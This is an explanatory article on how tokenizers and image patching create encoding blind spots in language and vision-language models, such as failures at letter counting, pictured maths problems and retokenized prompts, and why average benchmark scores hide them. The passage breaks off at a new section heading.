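# Blind spots created by input representation, and why average scores hide them

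## How text, numbers and images are encoded for a model

Input representation is the form in which data reaches a machine-learning model. Models compute only with lists of numbers, so software must first convert every sentence, sum or photograph that people give them. The conversion follows fixed rules that differ between models. The choice of rules makes no visible difference to the answer for most inputs, but for some it determines whether the answer is right.

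Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the word problems of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, both as typed text and as black-on-white pictures of the same text. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), solved 93.6% of the typed questions and 30.7% of the pictured ones. When the researchers had it copy out the words in each picture and then gave it that copy as an ordinary typed question, it scored 94.8%, so it could both read the pictures and do the sums. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the loss across their models to shorter answers. Given a picture, the models wrote 5 to 19 times less and skipped the working. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed no such gap (95.8% typed, 96.5% pictured), but its score fell to 85.1% when the instruction came as text and the question as a picture.

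### From text to tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and each has its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers set the vocabulary before they train the model, and they must choose how large the pieces should be. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still have no entry for a new word. Single characters avoid that problem but make very long sequences, which take more computation to process. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is a compromise between the two, and Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) describe it as the de facto standard in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*.

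BPE builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring entries into a new one. *Tokenization algorithms*, a page in Hugging Face's software documentation, uses a toy text containing "hug" ten times, "pug" five, "pun" twelve, "bun" four and "hugs" five. The vocabulary starts as the seven letters in those words. The most common pair is "u" followed by "g", which appears 20 times, so the algorithm adds "ug" to the vocabulary and replaces the two letters with it wherever they appear together. It then counts the pairs again. "p" followed by "u" had appeared 17 times, but five of those were in "pug", where the "u" is now part of "ug". The most common pair is now "u" followed by "n", with 16, so "un" joins the vocabulary. Next comes "hug", with 15. The algorithm stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

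To encode new text, the tokenizer applies these merges in the same order. With the three merges above, it encodes "bug", a word not in the toy text, as "b" and "ug". Many real systems start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so they can encode any string in any script. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, made up of 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one end-of-text marker. Some newer vocabularies have more than 256,000 entries.

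The procedure chooses which pairs to merge by frequency alone, without regard to spelling, meaning or the place value of a digit. Developers impose some rules by hand through a pre-tokenizer, which first splits the text into chunks, typically at spaces and punctuation. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so "New York" cannot be a single token in most tokenizers, however common it is, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*. The pre-tokenizer also limits how digits can be grouped. GPT-4o's allows runs of one to three digits, according to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), while GPT-2's set no maximum length.

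Take the sentence "I ate 3333 pears." Anthropic keeps the tokenizer of its Claude models private but offers a service that counts tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used counts from September 2026 to infer where the cuts fall in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After "I ate" come seven tokens:

> space | 333 | 3 | space | pears (two tokens) | full stop

Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, splits the same sentence differently. It uses four tokens for the number, one for each 3, where the other model uses two. It also attaches the second space to the word that follows.

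The tokenizer then replaces each piece with its ID, which is its number in the vocabulary. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so anyone can inspect the IDs. Sanders (2022) ran "2 + 2 = 4" through three of them in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*. GPT-3's tokenizer returns five IDs: 17, 1343, 362, 796, 604. The first 2 is token 17, but the second is token 362 because it includes the space before it. GPT-4's tokenizer returns seven IDs because it keeps the space before a digit as a separate token, so both 2s are token 17.

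Each ID is a row number in a table, and the model does no arithmetic on it. The row holds the token's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents that token. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*), and training adjusts the values in them. What the model can do with a token depends on what training has put into its row and the layers that process it. The IDs don't indicate how tokens are related. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, the number 740 has ID 37779 and 741 has ID 47572, according to the LessWrong thread *A new class of glitch tokens*, so the model has to learn from text that the two numbers are neighbours.

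A new version of a model can also use a new tokenizer, so a finding about how one version encodes a text may not hold for the next. The software developer Simon Willison ran the Claude Opus 4.7 system prompt through Anthropic's token counter and got 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6.

### From pixels to embeddings

Images have no words or spaces to split at, so vision-language models split them by geometry. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes the process as a sequence of four steps: preprocessing, division into patches, processing by a vision encoder, and projection into the language model.

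Preprocessing an image mostly means resizing it, because the encoder accepts only certain dimensions. Some models use one fixed size. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, pads every picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Qwen3-VL stays closer to the original size. According to *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), it adjusts each side to a multiple of 32 pixels and rescales further only if the total pixel count falls outside set limits. The InternVL models cut a large picture into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and add a small copy of the whole picture. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) puts the maximum at 13 tiles.

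Next, software lays a grid over the pixels and cuts the image into patches, squares of P by P pixels. An image of height H and width W gives

N = (H × W) / P²

patches, the formula in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025). For a square image 448 pixels wide and patches 14 pixels wide, each side holds 448 / 14 = 32 patches, and N is 32 × 32 = 1,024.

Each of those patches starts as a list of 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder multiplies this list by a matrix learned in training to produce the patch's embedding. A text token's embedding comes from a table with a fixed number of rows, but a patch can hold any arrangement of colours, so the encoder has to compute its embedding. The encoder then adds information about the patch's position in the grid and runs all the embeddings through layers that let patches influence one another.

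Smaller patches keep finer detail, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, but they lengthen the sequence and require more computation. Halving the patch size P quadruples the number of patches N. Many models therefore merge neighbouring patches after encoding them. InternVL3.5 combines each 2 by 2 block, which reduces the 1,024 embeddings of the worked case to 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, starts from a larger image and averages each 4 by 4 block.

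| Model | Image size | Patches | Embeddings after merging | Pixels behind each embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 576 (no merging) | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5, one tile | 448 × 448 | 1,024 | 256 | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen3-VL, for an image of this size | 448 × 448 | 784 | 196 | 32 × 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 256 | 56 × 56 |

The last step is projection. The vision encoder and the language model use embeddings of different lengths, so one or two more learned layers convert the encoder's embeddings into ones the language model can use. These converted embeddings, called visual tokens, join the embeddings of the typed words in one sequence. The language model then treats a square of pixels and a piece of a word the same way, as a list of numbers at a position.

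### What counts as an encoding blind spot

An encoding blind spot is a set of inputs that a model gets wrong because of how they are encoded, though it handles the same content when it is encoded differently. One can test for a blind spot by changing only the encoding and checking whether the result changes.

For text the test has an exact form. A tokenizer always cuts a given string in one way, the canonical segmentation, but other cuts are usually possible. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, give the example of "unbelievable", which is one token (ID 66917) in one model's vocabulary and which the same vocabulary can also spell as "un", "bel" and "ievable" (602, 8145 and 179086). Both sequences turn back into exactly the same word. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) writes T(x) for the set of all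 token sequences that decode to the string x. If f is the model, the ideal is that

f(t₁) = f(t₂) for any t₁ and t₂ in T(x),

so that the output depends on the text and not on the cuts. A small departure from this is harmless. It becomes a blind spot when it turns right answers into wrong ones, and does so regularly for inputs of a certain kind. One mismatch on one question could be chance, since many models give varying answers even to an identical prompt.

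The same principle applies to pictures, but someone has to check that the two forms carry the same content. For example, a picture of a typed question carries the same content as the text only if it is sharp enough for a person to read.

Missing knowledge looks different under this test. A model that never learned the boiling point of ethanol will fail the question typed, pictured or respelled. Faulty reasoning also tends to survive a change of form: a model that adds where it should multiply will do so in any typeface. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, build the distinction into their scoring. They put each question to a model as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and discard the questions it fails in all three forms, on the grounds that these show inability and not inconsistency. Their failure rate is

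(questions right in at least one form but not in all) / (questions right in at least one form).

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, fails 10 in every form, and answers 72 correctly in every form. Its success on the remaining 18 depends on the form, so the rate is 18 out of the 90 questions it answers correctly in at least one form, or 20%. Van Sprang and colleagues also have the model transcribe each image, to distinguish a failure to read the characters from a failure to use them.

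Blind spots are harder to separate from reasoning failures than from gaps in knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on maths problems shown as images looked like reasoning errors, because models in that experiment skipped steps. They still count as a blind spot here, because showing the problems as images caused the errors and typing them out removed them. The definition covers what triggers a failure and leaves open where in the model it occurs.

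An encoding can cause failure in five ways:

1. It can discard detail, as when software shrinks a picture 4,000 pixels wide to 896 and a line four pixels thick ends up thinner than one.
2. It can conceal detail inside a unit, as when a whole word arrives as one token and the model has no direct view of its letters.
3. It can use units that the model rarely met in training, such as an undertrained token, one that is in the vocabulary but appeared seldom or never in the training text.
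4. It can give one content several forms, as in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, where "red" has three different IDs depending on its capital letter and the space before it.
5. Its units may not line up with those of the task, as when GPT-4o's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, a rule that *TokEval* (2026) documents, while column addition proceeds from the right.

These overlap, and a single error can have more than one of them behind it. The pictured maths problems belong mainly under the fourth.

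### Benchmarks and average scores

Developers normally judge a model by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. GSM8K is one. Another is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields of knowledge. The figure that developers publish is usually accuracy:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[model's answer = correct answer]

Here N is the number of questions, and the bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy is an aggregate metric, one score averaged over a whole test, so a failure confined to a few questions barely changes it.

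Besides averaging scores, most benchmarks present each question in only one form, which can also hide blind spots. Schild and de Melo note that image tests commonly show every picture at one resolution, which assumes that resolution does not matter. Similarly, GSM8K comes as typed text, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 94% on it in that form. Testing only the typed version would not reveal that the model scores 31% on pictures of the same questions.

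## Letters hidden inside tokens

Spelling is the simplest example of detail that an encoding hides inside a unit. Tokenizers typically split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). A model that has to count the r's therefore receives three ID numbers and looks up an embedding for each. The IDs don't show that "raw" has one r and "berry" has two.

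To answer straight away, the model has to do three things before it produces its first word:

1. recall the spelling of each token;
2. find the r's, of which there are none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry";
3. add them up to get 3.

A model that answers immediately must recall the letters and count them in a single pass through its layers, without writing down intermediate results. If it first writes the word out as "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter normally gets its own token. The model can then recall one letter at a time and count the items in a list that is now part of its input. This makes the task easier but doesn't guarantee the right answer. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes a transcript in which a model spelled the word correctly, with hyphens between the letters, and still answered 2.

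Running code removes most of the difficulty. Uzan and Pinter (2025) point out in *CharBench* that questions about a word's letters translate directly into simple commands, such as one that counts the r's in a string. Programming languages store a word as characters, so the model only has to copy the word into the command and report the result.

### How a model learns spelling

People rarely write that "berry" contains two r's, because any reader can see it. So a model has to infer spellings from indirect evidence, such as misspellings, words spelled out letter by letter, and related strings that the tokenizer splits differently.

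Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, express the shortage of evidence as mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

One paper argues that, for a model trained on tokens, the text around a word carries almost no information about the word's spelling. Taken literally, the paper's formula doesn't give that result, since context helps to predict a word and the word determines its letters. But the underlying point is sound, because the training data consist of token IDs and leave out the link between each ID and its letters.

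To find out when a model makes that link, Cosma and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Its words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, each a single token. The models learned 19 tasks, 12 of them on characters (such as deleting every "r" or reversing each word) and 7 on whole words. None involved counting. The character skills appeared late and suddenly. With 8,192 four-letter words in the vocabulary, a model with 10 million parameters had not acquired them after 750,000 training steps. A model with 45 million parameters began to acquire them at step 180,000, and one with 150 million at step 81,000. (The researchers put the onset where accuracy passes 0.5%, so these figures mark the first signs of the skill and not mastery.)

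A larger vocabulary delayed the onset. With 16,384 words, it came at steps 260,000 and 110,000 for the two larger models, 1.44 and 1.36 times as late. Cosma and colleagues explain the onset using percolation theory, in which a model learns links between tokens and letters one at a time and generalises suddenly once it has enough of them. Their explanation predicts that the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should delay the onset by a factor of about 1.41, which is close to the observed delays.

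Cosma and colleagues also added a small component that gives the model direct access to the letters in each token. The 45-million-parameter model then reached the onset of learning at step 53,000 with either vocabulary. On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the standard model did not learn the character tasks during the run. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and learn to spell common words, so the experiment is better evidence about what slows learning than about how well models can eventually learn these tasks.

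Large models seem to reconstruct spellings as they process a word. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that models rely on their middle and later layers to recover the characters in a token. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, trained simple classifiers to predict how often each letter occurs in a string from Qwen2.5-7B's internal values. The classifiers did poorly on the embeddings and much better after two or three layers. They did better on normal words than on misspelled ones, and worst on random letters. These findings are compatible if information about letters becomes available early but the model uses it only later.

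### Counting letters and locating them

Language models can often spell a word without being able to use that spelling in other tasks. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, giving each model four worked examples per task. The models spelled out common words well but did much worse when they had to insert, delete, replace or swap letters. As a control, the researchers tested the same operations on words in a sentence. The models did far better, so they had understood the instructions. The widest gap between the word and letter versions was 72.8 percentage points, for Command-R+ on insertion. Most of the models also scored near or below chance when choosing which of two words was spelled more like a third, though nearly all of them could pick the one closer in meaning.

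CUTE uses frequent words, most of them single tokens, so it cannot show whether the way a tokenizer splits a word matters. Uzan and Pinter designed CharBench to measure that. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a corpus and asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, four kinds of question about them. The models had to answer with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

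| Question | Example (answer) | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | "s" in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | "e" in "cheese" (2, counting from 0) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does a letter last occur? | "n" in "cinnamon" (7, counting from 0) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

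The famous question, how many times a letter appears in a word, is the easiest of the four, and its errors have little to do with where the word is split into tokens. Across the models, the correlation between a correct count and the number of tokens in the word averaged −0.05. Correct counts correlated much more strongly with the number of occurrences to count, at −0.31, and with the length of the word, at −0.21. Different models also failed on different words, which suggests that no particular set of words is hard to count in.

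Errors in locating letters are related to tokenization. GPT-4o was less accurate at locating a letter inside a longer token, with correlations of −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last occurrences. Token length predicted its errors better than any other property Uzan and Pinter measured. But the effect is modest, since these correlations account for only 6% or 7% of the variation in correctness. Averaged over all seven models, token length was not the best predictor for either question.

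This weakens one common explanation, that models miscount the r's in "strawberry" because of how the tokenizer splits it. It weakens the broader claim, that models struggle because they don't receive letters, much less. CharBench compares words split into different numbers of tokens, but whether a word arrives as one token or three, most of its letters are inside a larger unit. Testing the broader claim requires text whose characters arrive separately, as they do in some scripts. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) cite an earlier finding that ordinary language models score nearly 100% on the Amharic part of a multilingual version of CUTE, despite having trained on very little Amharic text. They suggest that this is because tokenizers typically have no merged tokens for the script and so fall back on single bytes.

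Models can also count characters accurately when their training rewards it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text whose lines all have about the same width. To place a line break correctly, the model needs the width of the earlier lines, the number of characters so far in the current line, and the length of the next word, none of which it receives directly. The paper found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the total as a position along a curve in its internal values. Other components compare that position with the line width to calculate how much room is left. Models probably learn this more readily than letter counting because wrapped text is common in training data and the task requires only each token's length. To count r's, a model needs each token's full spelling, which rarely helps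 to predict the next word.

### Tasks that depend on exact characters

Hou and colleagues built SubTokenTest in response to the objection that counting letters is trivia people don't need a machine to do, and that a model can fail at it and still be excellent at everything they do need. SubTokenTest has 1,700 items from practical tasks that depend on exact characters but require little other reasoning. The tasks include masking the middle digits of phone, card and identity numbers, reading a game board drawn in text characters, restoring words in which look-alike symbols have replaced letters, and laying out a table with aligned columns.

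The tests included DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers. They also included OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high reasoning settings. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers, except in the last row, which gives the rate of correct alignment.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
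| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Mask sensitive numbers | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Find diagonal lines on a game board | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 | 94 |
| Restore look-alike characters | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 | 91 |
| Write and read Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |
| Align the columns of a table | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 | 36 |

Written reasoning helps for the same reason that spelling out "strawberry" does. DeepSeek-R1 split the tokens of the game board into single characters before it looked for lines. The cleanest comparison is within o4-mini, where only the reasoning setting changes, and that change more than doubles the score on diagonal lines. Reasoning also makes responses much longer. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used an average of 21 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 used 2,102. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 got only 40% of the ciphers exactly right,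 although its answers were very close to the correct ones (a similarity score of 0.96 out of 1), and it aligned tables correctly about a third of the time.

More reasoning did not reliably help small models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did worse on most tasks than the version without reasoning. On DNA and protein sequences, its accuracy peaked at around 2,000 tokens of reasoning, then fell as it repeated itself.

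The masking task is probably the best answer to the objection. DeepSeek-V3 nearly always identified which numbers to mask (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but it got every character right in only 54% of cases. Someone relying on it would find the right numbers masked at the wrong digits. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) adds long numbers, spelling mistakes, abbreviations and rhyme to the list of things that depend on the characters inside a token. A model with a code interpreter could handle many of these tasks exactly, as long as it recognises that it should use the interpreter. The objection therefore holds for letter counting itself, but much less well for the general ability to work with the characters inside tokens.

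SubTokenTest dates from January 2026, and GPT-5 is now several releases old. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026), which is about cutting the same text into different tokens, already describes letter counting as a past embarrassment for frontier models. A right answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence that the problem is past, because the question is so well known. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly, but that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on slight variations. An extra r in the word and a distracting parenthesis misled Gemini. These are hand-picked examples from a few attempts, so they show that the failures existed but not how common they were. The results suggest that the models of late 2026 should manage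 most tasks of this kind if they can write out their reasoning or run code, and that the risk is greatest where a product makes them answer at once.

### Models that read bytes

A more direct remedy is to give the model the characters. Byte-level models read text as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store it, and an unaccented English letter is one byte. The difficulty is again that long sequences take more computation, and byte sequences are at least four times as long as token sequences. Most recent designs therefore group the bytes inside the model. A few small layers read the bytes, a large network runs once per group, and more small layers turn its output back into bytes. The designs differ mainly in where they place the group boundaries.

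- **Byte Latent Transformer (BLT)**, from Meta, uses predictability. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, train a small separate model to predict the next byte and compute its uncertainty, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all possible bytes v. A new group starts where H exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and forms a group of its own. The "e" starts another, which runs to the end of the name because the rest is easy to guess.
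- **H-Net** compares the internal representation of each byte with that of the byte before it, and places a boundary where the two differ enough. It learns this comparison together with the rest of the model.
- **Bolmo**, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a finished token-based model and learns to imitate its tokenizer's boundaries. It looks one byte ahead, which helps it to end a group after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers".

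Byte models gain less on character tasks than one might expect. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Bolmo* that Bolmo 7B scores 78.6% on CUTE, against 56.9% for Olmo 3, the model they converted. But Bolmo's extra training data included exercises in the style of CUTE. Olmo 3 reached 72.9% with the same extra training and its original tokenizer, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the training and one quarter from the bytes. The 7B version of BLT scored 52.3%, below the original Olmo 3. Among smaller models, the two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2%, against 27.5% for the token-based OLMo 2 1B. Minixhofer and colleagues note that Olmo 3 probably trained on far more text than the older byte models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reading bytes.

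Edman and Fraser isolated it by training models of several designs from scratch on the same 4 billion words. They then trained each model on 500 examples of every CUTE task they used, either alone or mixed into ordinary text, where the examples made up 1% of the total. Speeds are relative to the model that processes bytes in every layer.

| Design (24 layers) | CUTE, exercises alone | CUTE, exercises diluted | Training speed | Speed in use |
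|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Byte layers alternating with word layers | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Word layers early, the closest match to BLT and Bolmo | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Given the same text and exercises, the byte model got nearly everything right and the token model less than half. This is the strongest evidence here that tokens make character tasks harder. The table also explains the disappointing scores of BLT and H-Net, since grouping bytes brings back part of the problem. In smaller, 12-layer models, Edman and Fraser traced the loss to attention, which passes information between positions. After training on the exercises alone, a model that used bytes for attention and words for most other processing scored 64.0%, while a model with the reverse arrangement scored 1.4%.

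Reading bytes does not seem to reduce general ability much. Bolmo scores 68.0% on GSM8K against 73.1% for Olmo 3, but Olmo 3 falls to 67.6% after the same extra training. Bolmo generates about 125 bytes of text a second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3. The design that does best on characters is less than a third as fast as a token model in both training and use. When Minixhofer and colleagues published their results in December 2025, all the leading language models still used tokens.

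## Alternative token sequences and undertrained tokens

Like "unbelievable", most words have several possible segmentations. Jain and colleagues give the example of "probable", which can also be split into "prob" and "able" if the vocabulary contains both pieces. A word of n letters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, or 128 for "probable". The vocabulary won't contain all of the pieces, but the number of segmentations multiplies with each word, so even a short sentence has a very large number of them.

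Alternative token sequences almost never appear in training. The tokenizer always returns "probable" as one token, so "prob" followed by "able" practically never occurs. The model has a separate embedding for each of these three tokens and no direct evidence that "probable" is the same text as "prob" followed by "able". Developers can provide that evidence by varying how text is split during training, as DeepSeek did for some tokens made of several punctuation marks in DeepSeek-V3, but most use the canonical segmentation throughout.

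### Changing the cuts in a prompt

Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens, which shows how much the split affects a model's performance. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three open chat models on 20 benchmarks with the text tokenized normally, split at random into smaller tokens, and split into single characters. The paper reports retention, the share of its normal score that a model keeps.

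| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average retention, random cuts | 93.4% | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| Average retention, single characters | 90.8% | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| GSM8K score, normal and random cuts | 87.3%, 81.2% | 82.0%, 70.3% | 73.9%, 50.8% |
| MMLU score, normal and random cuts | 71.7%, 68.0% | 68.2%, 56.6% | 59.5%, 43.2% |
| ARC-Challenge score, normal and random cuts | 86.4%, 84.6% | 76.2%, 62.1% | 77.0%, 39.6% |

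These models had been trained on canonical segmentations, so it is surprising that they could read the questions at all. Still, retention slightly overstates the result on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. OLMo 2 keeps 51% of its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. But guessing among four options would score about 25%, and OLMo 2 keeps only 28% of the points it normally scores above that level.

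The damage generally grows as the pieces get smaller, but accuracy improves on some tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B received words split into single characters, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a code snippet. The improvement in counting letters fits the earlier evidence that tokens conceal spelling.

Jain and colleagues (June 2026) looked at how this tolerance develops. They took saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training and gave them programming problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks. Each token in the prompt had a 50% chance of being recut at random. At every layer, they compared the model's internal values at the end of the prompt with the values for the canonical segmentation:

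x = h(t) − h(t₀)

Here t₀ is the canonical segmentation, t is another segmentation, and h is the hidden state, a list of values. If the model treated both segmentations as the same text, x would be zero. During training, the average shift and its spread both shrank in most layers, but neither disappeared. The average shift grew in the last layer, but that layer only rescales the values from the layer before it, so the rescaling may explain part of the growth.

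A further test suggests that the model does recognise retokenized text and can match it to the normal version. Jain and colleagues measured how well OLMo-2 7B predicts Wikipedia passages, using surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Surprisal averaged about 2.5 when the model was given only the passage, equivalent to a probability of 8% per token. When a retokenized copy of the passage came first, surprisal fell to about 0.06, or a probability of 94%. The model's ability to use the copy improved gradually during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

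Performance on the programming problems also rose gradually, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. This happened with both retokenized and ordinary prompts, so the jump is weak evidence that fine-tuning teaches a special tolerance for unusual tokenizations. A model that gets better at programming will solve more problems with either kind of prompt. Ordinary prompts remained more reliable at every stage.

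Zheng and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Given an oddly cut prompt, base models, which have had only pretraining, produced strings such as "haviin" and "hoome". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated oddly cut words correctly 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the chat version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably distinguish odd cuts from spelling mistakes. Given one misspelled word and one correctly spelled but oddly cut word, and asked which contained a mistake, the base version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the chat version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

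So the model seems to treat an unusual segmentation as a typo. A base model continues text in the same style, so it adds more typos, while a chat model has learned to answer in clean prose however the question is written. Experiments on a small Llama model support this. After normal fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its output were common English words. Without the markers that separate the instruction from the response, the figure was 7%. Fine-tuning on passages cut in two, with markers but no instructions, gave 18%, so the markers alone weren't enough either.

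An unusual segmentation occasionally helps. Jain and colleagues tried 256 random segmentations of each of five HumanEval prompts, and 20 of the 1,280 led to a working program. They then joined tokens in those 20 prompts one pair at a time, keeping a change only if the model still produced a working program. This yielded 459 more successful segmentations, all for three of the five problems, but none of the merges led back to the canonical segmentation. The model always chose its most probable next token in these runs, so random sampling of the output can't explain the differences.

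### Words that the tokenizer splits

Most users never send a retokenized prompt, but every tokenizer splits some words in ordinary text. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, examined whether models make more mistakes on questions that contain such words. They assigned each question a tokenization penalty, a number meant to express how badly the tokenizer had cut it, and compared the penalties of questions that a model got right and wrong. A word that is a single token has no penalty. For a word w in k pieces, the penalty that worked best was

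CP(w) = (weight / k) × Σ (1 − P(piece | text before it))

P is the probability that the model gives to each piece, and the weight is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. The penalty is high when the pieces are hard to predict.

Across seven datasets and four models, this penalty was significantly higher for wrong answers in 17 of the 28 combinations, where chance alone would produce one or two. But counting the split words gave a significant difference in 12 combinations, and so did counting all the tokens in the question, so much of the relationship may come from longer questions and rarer words. The better result for CP has a similar weakness, because CP uses the model's own predictions, and a word the model assigns low probability may make a question harder however the tokenizer splits the word.

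The relationship sometimes runs the other way. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, for three of the four models the questions answered correctly tended to have more split words. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and describe tokenization as a weak cause of errors. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini wrongly answered that "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand" did not follow from a similar sentence, but answered correctly when "hide" replaced "bury". The tokenizer splits "bury" and keeps "hide" whole, but the two words also differ in meaning, so the example does not show that tokenization caused the error. Splitting "bury" differently in the same sentence would have separated the two explanations.

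### Phantom edits

Ayoobi and colleagues (January 2026) studied segmentations that models produce themselves. They took news articles, put square brackets around 5% of the words (leaving out very common ones such as "the"), and told models to replace the bracketed words and change nothing else. Across more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes returned the original word split into different tokens, which Ayoobi and colleagues call a phantom edit. In their interpretation, the model "believes" it has replaced the word because the token IDs have changed. The paper reports ten models but lists eleven, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

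The brackets suggest a simpler explanation for many of these cases. A common word usually has one token that includes the space before it and another that doesn't. In "on [Saturday]", the word follows a bracket, so the tokenizer uses the token without the space. If the model copies the word but drops the brackets, the normal tokenization of "on Saturday" uses the token with the space, so the IDs differ only because the punctuation does. For Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced one token with one other token, and Ayoobi and colleagues link these to pairs that differ by a leading space. The tokens in such a pair decode to different strings, which match only after spaces are ignored.

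Dropped brackets don't account for every phantom edit. A word often needs more tokens without its leading space than with it, so dropping the brackets should mostly reduce the token count. In the Gemma data, it fell in only 2.3% of phantom edits and rose in 19.7%. Some of those increases could be true resegmentations, such as "unbelievable" coming back in three pieces. The models also sampled their output with a fair amount of randomness, which makes unusual tokens more likely. Marking the words without brackets, and counting only outputs whose characters match exactly, would show how many phantom edits remain.

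Neither explanation requires the model to hold a belief. The experiment can't distinguish copying a word without replacing it from trying to replace it and mistaking different token IDs for a different word, because both produce the same output. When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits, phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5% of trials, and most models left fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could find replacements all along. That may be true, but blocking a word's tokens also makes it harder to write that word again, so replacements would increase in any case.

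### Prompts that end partway through a token

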